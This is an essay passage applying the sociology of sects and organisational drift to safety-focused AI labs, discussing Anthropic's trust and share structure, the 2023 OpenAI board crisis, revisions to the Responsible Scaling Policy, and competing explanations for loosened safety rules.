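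Staff have sometimes reformed AI companies. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI's staff had a longer-lasting success in 2024, after the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from those agreements.

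Reformers at a lab have less leverage than a Methodist minister with a full church, because a congregation can pay for itself while a safety team depends on the company for salaries and computing power. Managers can also dismiss troublesome employees, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026, though it denies firing them for speaking out. Staff have had influence mainly because they were hard to replace. As AI agents take over more of the research, a threat to resign will probably worry managers less.

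Finke and Stark's argument about the clergy suggests that a collapse in Anthropic's share price could leave its staff more committed to safety on average. Work at Anthropic has never paid better, so the company now attracts people who care mostly about money. Many of them might leave if the share price collapsed, though the remaining staff would have much less money to spend on safety.

### Staying small and apart

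The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today, yet they still drive buggies and refuse mains electricity. They have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, so they don't need to appeal to outsiders for converts. They usually end schooling after the eighth grade, which limits the careers that might draw young people away, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that they had a right to do so. Their congregations have stayed small. Each has a few dozen families who worship in one another's homes, and it divides when it gets too big.

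The Amish have not avoided change altogether. As farmland has become more expensive, many men have taken jobs in workshops, factories and construction, where they deal with outsiders every day. The Amish also have very little influence on how anyone else lives. That would be a failure for a lab whose founders hoped to make AI safer everywhere, though it isn't one for a group that wants to be left alone.

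Safe Superintelligence chose a version of this plan. Its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and described their investors as aligned with their goal, Fortune (2024) reported. Ilya Sutskever explained that by "safe" he meant safe in the way that nuclear engineers use the word, as opposed to the moderation of offensive content, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

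The company kept to the plan for at least two years. By March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had about 20 employees and no revenue, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*. In the first half of that year, Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy it. Daniel Gross, one of his two co-founders, left for Meta that July.

Safe Superintelligence's small size has protected it from the dilution that comes with hiring thousands of people, but has not made it independent. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker took a substantial stake in July 2026, and that Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, the total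 raised at $7 billion and the staff at more than 50. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

One of those investors, Gavin Baker, said Safe Superintelligence would launch its first language model within days. The company does not appear to have launched one publicly since, so it may still be keeping its original promise in late 2026. If it sells a model before building a safe superintelligence, it will have given up the most distinctive part of its plan.

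In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI gradually, and that development might take longer than expected. Someone with no investors could change their mind for those reasons. Sutskever has said little in public about the company's plans, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether investors had influenced him.

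An Amish family can own its farm outright, but a lab has to keep buying or renting more computing power. A lab that sells nothing doesn't have to please customers, but it depends on investors for all its funding. Those investors may be patient, especially if they believe in the founder, but they can refuse to put in more money.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Organisations can also use rules to try to hold their members to a creed. In the survey of Holiness clergy in Oregon, denomination affected ministers' beliefs more than age or parentage did, so what an organisation teaches and requires probably matters. But someone needs the power to enforce the rules, and Anthropic's leaders have already revised the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's nearest equivalent to a written creed, eight times.

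Anthropic has tried to counter the drift by deciding who chooses its directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the arrangements in the company's October 2026 filing.

| Holder | Power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one special share | Elects a majority of the board | No fixed date |
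| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9 percent of the vote, however many shares they own | No fixed date |

The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which by a rough calculation gives the seven of them a tenth of the company. If they gave away 80 percent of their shares, as pledged, they would own about 2 percent and still have more than half the vote. Without this arrangement, a founder who kept the pledge would lose influence.

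If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore give the decision to public shareholders. This makes the arrangement weakest when the founders disagree about the company's direction, which is when a schism would be most likely.

Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This makes a quick takeover harder, because in any single year shareholders can replace only some of the directors they elect.

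The trust is meant to look after the mission. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, and they choose their own successors. But of the first five trustees, announced in 2023, only the chair remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Those who left include Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. The other current trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat is empty. They are distinguished and probably hard to intimidate, but none of them made a career in AI safety.

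An empty seat on the board can matter even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer loops, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. The trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. The other three directors included Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted him if the other two had sided with him.

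### How the trust can be changed

When Anthropic set up the trust, it called it an experiment and gave shareholders a way to correct mistakes. Large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majorities would rise over time. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes the thresholds in an earlier version of the company's certificate. One route to amending it required the support of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85 percent of the total voting power.

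The rules may have changed since then. By October, according to loops, the certificate let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by large majorities. Any way of overriding the trustees would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

If a threshold of 85 percent of the vote still applied, the founders could block any change, since the public has at most 49.9 percent. To make a change themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percent, or about 70 percent of the public's votes. That would be a strong protection, but outsiders can't confirm that it exists without seeing the agreement.

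According to the filing, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the provisions under which the trust could lose its special share "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the trust did lose that share, KSL reports, directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' interests against a wider good. The wish for flexibility is reasonable, since a company that could never amend its trust might be stuck with a bad design, but the same flexibility could help someone who wanted to get rid of the trust.

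Some critics doubt that the trust will do much. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and a former employee who said the trust had no meaningful power. Most boards also lack authority over daily decisions, and people who choose a company's directors can influence it without managing it. Still, there is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers. The trustees and managers may agree, they may settle disagreements privately, or the trustees may be reluctant to use their power.

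The law professor Ann Lipton said that people either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or they don't, but that the real constraint either way is that "Anthropic needs money". The special shares stop investors from voting out a director who delays a model, but the company would still have to pay for its computing power.

### Protecting the aims or the people in charge

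The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to shield them from pressure by outside shareholders. That protects the mission if the founders are more committed to it than the shareholders are, but if the founders lost interest, the same votes would protect them from anyone who wanted to restore it.

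Because Joseph Rutherford controlled the Jehovah's Witnesses, ordinary members could do little about either his approach to the Nazis or his return to defiance. The arrangements differ in what would happen if the leaders themselves wanted to abandon the founding aims.

| Arrangement | Outsiders press the leaders to give up the aims | The leaders want to give up the aims |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' special share | Leaders can refuse | No obstacle |
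| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its directors can support a refusal | Its directors can dismiss the chief executive |
| Selling no products | No customers to lose | No obstacle |
| Published safety policy | Leaders can cite it when they refuse | They can rewrite it, but critics will notice |
| Staff who share the aims | They can support a refusal | They can protest or resign |

Only the trust has the formal power to stop Anthropic's leaders from abandoning the aims, and it will use that power only if the trustees still hold those aims and notice what is happening. The founders' share mostly preserves their control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure as a whole could protect long-term research from impatient investors but leaves a few people with great authority over how others use AI.

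The two special shares could also work against each other. The founders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and they run the company day to day. If the trustees tried to remove a founder, they would face a determined minority on the board and a staff the founders had hired.

### The five days when OpenAI's board tried

OpenAI's directors tried to use this kind of power in November 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, with no obligation to maximise profit. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from OpenAI that day.

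The directors began losing control almost immediately. They appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back, and two days later they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. They reportedly also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have undone the schism of 2020, but he declined. Microsoft then offered the staff jobs, and they threatened to accept. Even Sutskever signed their letter demanding that the board resign.

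Employees had several reasons to sign the public letter. Many were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse. They also expected to sell some of their shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. It was also hard to refuse once nearly everyone else had signed, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people believed the board was wrong.

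*The New York Times* reported that when executives warned OpenAI's board that it might destroy the company, Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. She had a point, because OpenAI's founders had created it to benefit humanity, and its charter described a situation in which it should stop competing. But most of the staff did not think the company should be sacrificed for its mission. Altman returned on the fifth day, and Toner and two of the others who had voted against him left the board.

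The directors' mistakes make it harder to say how much the structure was to blame. They gave staff almost no explanation and had not secured Microsoft's support beforehand. Toner did not say publicly until 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI answered by citing the outside review's conclusion that product safety was not the issue. If the directors had published a detailed case on the first day, more employees might have hesitated to sign.

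Anthropic's trustees would face a similar difficulty. Its employees also own valuable shares, and rivals would gladly hire them if the directors dismissed Dario Amodei. But Anthropic publishes its safety policy and regular reports on its models' risks, which would give the trustees one advantage. If a chief executive ignored a danger described in those reports, the trustees could show employees the relevant passage, whereas OpenAI's directors asked employees to take their word that Altman had not been candid.

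## Where the comparison fails

Some of the evidence for drift at OpenAI and Anthropic has explanations other than a loss of conviction. A company may loosen a rule because the rule didn't work, and it may come to resemble its rivals because they copied it. Labs also differ from sects in ways that could make the comparison misleading even where it seems to fit the facts.

### A loosened rule may be a lesson learned

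A lab can test many of its beliefs in a way a church can't. If Anthropic pays people to get past Claude's safeguards and they succeed, the safeguards were too weak. A Methodist who stopped preaching holiness had no comparable result to cite.

Events can test some religious claims too. Pitchford and colleagues note that around 1900, treatment by Christian Science practitioners compared well with ordinary medicine, and that some groups never recover from a failed prophecy. But the Morrisites, an offshoot of the Mormons, lost only a few members despite many failed prophecies. Many Morrisites had no friends outside the group, and those who left had to abandon their property and were often threatened with violent death.

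A safety-founded lab can learn from events whether a particular safeguard works, but it can learn little that way about the danger that led its founders to start it. If advanced AI carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, three years would pass without one 94 percent of the time (0.98³), so three quiet years would be very weak evidence that the founders' fear was mistaken.

Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defends the rewrite mainly as a way to learn from the old policy's design flaws. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a stake in the company's reputation, but some of what he reports is unflattering. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the old policy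 would otherwise have required a pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He also worries that the policy's focus on preventing theft of the models drew effort away from ordinary security.

Anthropic also found that its tests were seldom conclusive. It adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after supporting a laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic says this "zone of ambiguity" weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act.

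How would an outsider tell a lesson from an excuse? Four signs seem useful.

| Sign | Suggests learning | Suggests pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The lab changes the rule long before it applies | The lab changes it just before it would apply |
| Evidence | Outsiders can check what the lab found | The lab only asserts it |
| Direction | The lab tightens some rules and loosens others | The lab only loosens them |
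| Cost | The new rule costs the lab something | The new rule saves it time or money |

The February rewrite does moderately well on these signs. Anthropic took on the work and embarrassment of regular Risk Reports, and outsiders can check some of its findings. A METR staff member, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Of the policy's eight revisions, one only loosened rules, two only added to them, and the rest mostly did both. The timing is less favourable. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Anthropic declared one of them met in under nine months.

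Ambiguous test results also don't show that Anthropic had to drop its commitment to pause. In May 2025 it responded to uncertainty by becoming more cautious, and in February 2026 it cited the same uncertainty as a reason to promise less. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused when nobody could show the risk was high would seem to be raising a false alarm and would convince no one. That is a political judgment that no model test could have established.

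Karnofsky did not change his own mind about the pause. He writes that unilateral commitments were never a good idea. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments. This partly fits Niebuhr's account, in which people who never made the founding promise feel less bound by it. But Karnofsky helped METR design responsible scaling policies in 2023, and METR's original proposal let a company carry on if careless rivals did.

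In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the promise behind them. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

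Labs may have made most technical revisions because they learned something, which is a good reason not to count those revisions as drift. Learning is a much weaker explanation for the loss of the promise to pause.

### Rivals and lawmakers may have moved instead

A lab's difference from its rivals can shrink from either side:

change in the gap = change in the lab's strictness − change in its rivals' strictness

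Suppose a lab scores 8 for strictness and its rivals score 3. The gap falls from 5 to 2 if the lab relaxes to 5 or if the rivals rise to 6. Both count as drift under the sect-to-church model, but in the second case the lab has persuaded its rivals. In the Future of Life Institute's grades up to December 2025, OpenAI nearly caught up with Anthropic while both improved, which looks more like the second case.

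Safety policies like Anthropic's have also spread widely. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy at the May 2024 Seoul summit, four more joined later, and twelve have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

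The other companies may not simply have copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) suggests that companies may have produced similar frameworks because they faced similar pressure from regulators. The dates give this some support, since every company except Anthropic published after a government had begun asking for such policies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. That autumn the British government asked leading developers to set out their own policies for its AI summit, and OpenAI published one in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies came later. But Anthropic and METR had supplied much of the idea that governments were promoting, so Anthropic probably influenced its rivals partly through governments.

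Even the promise to pause spread, at least on paper. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, so it could make the promise as strict or lenient as it liked. Anthropic signed too, which makes it harder to argue that such a promise was always unworkable, though signing was much easier than pausing would have been.

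Lawmakers have copied the labs' safety paperwork more than their restraint. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, an approach that Ziosi et al. (2026) call "trust but verify" in the paper of that name. No California law yet sets a standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

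Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. This helps a lab that wants its practices to spread, but such a law can't show whether the lab would accept a rule it hadn't already chosen.

Lawmakers may soon go further than the labs have. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to submit to annual audits. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory independent testing and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations, and Congress could override state laws. In June two members of the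 House proposed a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The industry's leaders have also changed what they say. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they only wanted regulations that suited them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic met part of Sacks's challenge with its six-week delay in November.

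Rivals and lawmakers moved towards Anthropic on disclosure, which it can fairly call a victory. In February, Anthropic moved towards its rivals on pausing, and in the autumn nearly everyone began talking about restraint. A single measure of how much Anthropic differs from other labs would not show who moved on each issue.

### Did the founders ever put safety first?

Some critics in the safety movement think Anthropic was not very strict to begin with. They argue that its founders spent their years at OpenAI building more powerful models as fast as they could, then started a company to continue that work.

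Much of their evidence comes from Hao's *Empire of AI*. After OpenAI built GPT-2, an early language model, Amodei argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 four of Anthropic's seven future founders also helped write a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, and its publication let every other lab see what to try next.

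The critics see the same attitude after the founders left OpenAI. In April 2023, TechCrunch described an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. The following year, Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 that would have let California penalise developers before any harm occurred.

The founders and their allies have defended the pace of scaling. Amodei thought a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them. His team also wanted to train models using people's judgments of their answers, which required a model that could hold a real conversation. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, argues that if researchers had waited, cheap hardware would have accumulated and someone could later have scaled up much more suddenly. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra work the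 safety community could have done with more time.

Hao's reporting gives reasons to doubt another common reply, that somebody else would soon have built these models anyway. Google had invented the underlying technology but didn't fully commit to it until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders, and Chinese companies also waited for proof that it would be profitable. Amodei's plan also had a practical weakness, because it depended on OpenAI's leaders to hold the models back, and they began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

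I find the critics persuasive about speed but not about the rest of the founding. The founders believed in rapid scaling from the start, so Anthropic's large models aren't evidence that it abandoned its creed. Their quarrel with OpenAI was about release, commercial control and trust. Anthropic acted on that quarrel in 2022, when it kept the first Claude private and gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. It therefore had founding principles to lose, though fewer than people would expect if they thought its founders opposed powerful AI.

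Amodei has become stricter about regulation since 2024, which also doesn't fit a steady decline. That year, after legislators amended SB 1047, he told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By late 2026 he wanted a law that would force every developer to wait before using a much more powerful model to build the next one.

### Labs pay their members

The causes that sociologists give for drift depend on conditions in churches that labs only partly share.

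| Cause of drift in a sect | What it depends on | How well it applies to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Children who never chose the faith | People who belong by birth | Poorly, since employees apply for their jobs |
| Members grow richer | Members who start out poor | Partly, since staff own shares in the lab but were never poor |
| Relaxed rules attract half-hearted members | Worshippers who share what they produce | Partly for staff and hardly at all for customers |
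| Outsiders supply what the group needs | Supplies that outsiders can withhold | Very well, since a frontier lab needs far more capital than any sect |

Of the four causes of drift, dependence on outsiders applies best to AI labs and is the least religious. Pfeffer and Salancik wrote about organisations in general, and their argument applies to a steel company too. The causes that Niebuhr thought peculiar to sects, such as children inheriting their parents' faith, apply worst. The objection therefore weakens the religious theory more than it weakens the prediction that labs will drift.

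Paying people also makes change easier to reverse. A bishop who wants a stricter church must persuade thousands of members, any of whom can stop coming. A chief executive can move a hundred engineers to safety work in a week, as Anthropic's has begun to do, and most of them will go because it's their job. The next chief executive could move them back just as easily. We should therefore expect a lab's behaviour to swing more than a denomination's, so any short run of changes is poor evidence of a lasting trend.

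### Five years is not a generation

Methodism took about a century to change from sect to church, and Anthropic is not yet six years old. If drift takes generations, any change at Anthropic must have another cause.

The gap is smaller if we count newcomers instead of years. Anthropic has grown from 7 people to about 5,300, doubling roughly nine and a half times. The Amish population has doubled about every 20 years since 1900, so at that rate the same growth would take about 190 years.

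Part of Niebuhr's theory attributes a sect's drift to succession, as founders die or retire and leave their work to less committed heirs. Anthropic hasn't had a change of leaders. The founders who wrote the first Responsible Scaling Policy were still in charge when the company dropped its promise to pause, so succession doesn't explain that change. Pope's finding that sects often accommodate while their founders are alive makes this less surprising, but the succession part of Niebuhr's theory can't yet be tested at Anthropic.

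The things that rules govern also change faster in AI than in religion. Adventists have kept Saturday as the Sabbath for more than 150 years, and Saturday has not changed in that time. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, Claude mostly answered questions in a chat window, and now it writes software and works for hours without supervision. A lab that never revised its rules would soon have rules about products that no longer existed. Frequent revision alone is therefore not a sign of drift at a lab, although it would be at a church that kept revising its commandments.

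### Who bears the cost of a compromise

When Methodists gave up camp meetings, it was mostly Methodists who missed them, but if an AI lab relaxes a safeguard, people who have never used its products could suffer. Ziosi and colleagues write that AI models have already exploited previously unknown flaws in software and broken into outside databases.

Sects' compromises have sometimes harmed outsiders too. In 1933 the Jehovah's Witnesses issued a declaration attacking Jews to try to please the Nazis, and Adventist leaders praised Hitler's government. But most of what sociologists count as accommodation, such as a better-educated clergy or a more relaxed view of the cinema, harms no one outside the sect, so they can call it "drift" without implying that anyone should prevent it. Readers will care much more about whether a change at an AI lab is dangerous than about whether it makes the lab more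 like its rivals.

This difference also gives a lab a reason to take risks that has nothing to do with lost convictions. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, so the release is a bad idea. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and the release looks profitable. Its leaders could have made the same calculation on the day they founded it. (They may also care about the other $40 billion, which is partly what a founding commitment to safety is for.)

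Outsiders who bear the risks of AI have a reason to demand caution. In the sect model, society pulls a strict group towards laxity, and this is where the comparison fails most seriously. Voters, regulators and some customers want AI companies to be stricter, while investors and other customers may want them to move faster. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, where they don't tolerate crashes. If that happened, a lab could reduce its tension with society by becoming more careful, and so become less like a sect without compromising.

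### Explanations that need no religion

Other theories of how organisations lose or change their aims do not involve faith. They also make different predictions about when change should happen, so they can be compared at least roughly.

The sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, especially in Germany, for his book *Political Parties* (1911). These parties believed in democracy, but small groups of leaders ran them. Michels argued that any large party needs full-time officials, who come to know its business better than the members do and control its money and newspapers. The officials then try to preserve the organisation that gives them their position, even when this conflicts with its aims. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". In 1914 Germany's Social Democrats, who had long campaigned against war, voted to fund their country's part in the First World War,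 partly because they feared the government would otherwise suppress the party.

Michels would expect a lab to compromise once its leaders had a large organisation to protect, whatever its new recruits believed. OpenAI's crisis of 2023 partly fits this, because keeping the organisation together meant setting aside the directors' view of its mission. But Michels thought ordinary members were mostly passive, whereas OpenAI's staff decided the outcome. A lab also has bosses from the start, so it has no internal democracy to lose.

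In a 1966 article answering Michels, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash denied that social movement organisations must become more conservative as they age. A group may also disappear, join with others, split or become more radical, depending on how much support its cause has in society and how its rivals are doing. They added that if the leaders are more radical than the members, a passive membership lets the leaders keep the group radical. This describes the hope behind the Anthropic founders' special share quite well. On Zald and Ash's view, the timing of change should follow public feeling, and a group may tighten its rules when sympathy for its cause returns.

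Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) identifies three sources of isomorphism, the process by which organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful partners can force organisations to conform, organisations copy successful rivals when they're unsure what to do, and professionals carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. None of these depends on a lab's founding story. If they explain how labs change, labs should change soon after their rivals or the law does, and those without a safety creed should change in much the same way as those with one.

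All three sources are easy to find in AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote compliance documents to satisfy new laws. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, then launched it within four months of ChatGPT's success. The staff of rival labs increasingly resemble a single profession. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. People also move between the labs and the bodies that advise on regulating them. Since working on the "trust but verify" report, one author has gone to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one adviser to OpenAI.

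Microfinance, the practice of making very small loans to poor people, may be the closest comparison in business. Many microfinance lenders began as charities and later took money from commercial investors. Critics feared "mission drift", in which lenders would turn to richer customers because one large loan costs less to manage than many small ones. The Mexican lender Compartamos became their favourite example after it sold shares to the public in 2007 while charging poor borrowers very high interest. Its defenders answered that profits had allowed it to reach far more people.

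Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested this fear in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using data on several hundred lenders in dozens of countries over eleven years. They used average loan size as their main measure and found that it had not risen in the industry as a whole. Lenders also hadn't shifted towards city customers or away from group loans. However, average loans did tend to rise when profits or costs per customer went up. So commercial pressure seems to have mattered for individual lenders without dragging the whole industry off course. (Loan size is an imperfect measure, because a borrower who prospers may ask for a larger loan, which would be a success.)

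| Explanation | When a lab should loosen its rules |
|---|---|
| Sect model | Gradually, as newcomers outnumber founders and staff grow richer |
| Michels | Once leaders have a large organisation to protect, whoever has joined it |
| Zald and Ash | When public support for the cause weakens, with tightening when it recovers |
| DiMaggio and Powell | Soon after rivals or regulators change, whatever the lab's origins |
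| Mission drift in microfinance | When commercial funding arrives or costs rise |

Anthropic's policy revisions allow a crude test of the funding explanation. METR's *Published company policies* gives the month of nearly every version. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and clearly loosened something in five of them. In the same 22 months it secured large investments in November 2024, March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. Three of the five loosening revisions came in the same month as one of these investments or in the month before or after.

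We can learn very little from these dates about whether funding influenced the revisions. Twelve of the 22 months were that close to one of the four investments, so we would expect about 2.7 of the five revisions (5 × 12/22) to fall there even if funding had no influence. Anthropic also made smaller deals, and including them would put even more months near a funding round. A company that raises money this often can hardly change anything without doing so near a funding round.

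The effect of hiring on drift is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Dubach reports that Anthropic grew from a few hundred people to about 2,500 in the two years to late 2025, and it has roughly doubled since. Its revenue, computing bills and capabilities grew over the same period, so any theory that attributes drift to some kind of growth will fit.

Comparing changes across labs is more informative. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in its safety policy for cases where rivals were careless. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for dangerous releases by rivals. DeepMind did not begin as a breakaway from another AI lab. Three companies with different origins therefore made similar changes within about six months, which DiMaggio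 and Powell would predict but the sect model would not.

Labs also seem to change rules that are about to affect them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first applying it, and OpenAI published its revised framework the day before releasing its o3 model. A gradual change in who works at a lab can't explain this timing, although it could explain why few people inside objected. Companies may review their rules before a launch because that is when they must apply them, so the timing doesn't show bad faith.

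Zald and Ash's account fits the events of 2026 best. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, it cited a political climate hostile to regulation as one reason. By September the public and Congress were alarmed about AI, and Amodei called for a slower pace. He delayed a model in November, days after the company's shares began trading. The sect model, Michels and the microfinance critics would all predict that a company would be relaxing its rules by then, since it was larger, richer and more answerable to investors than ever. Two changes in one year could be a coincidence, though, and a better test will come if public alarm fades while Anthropic keeps growing.
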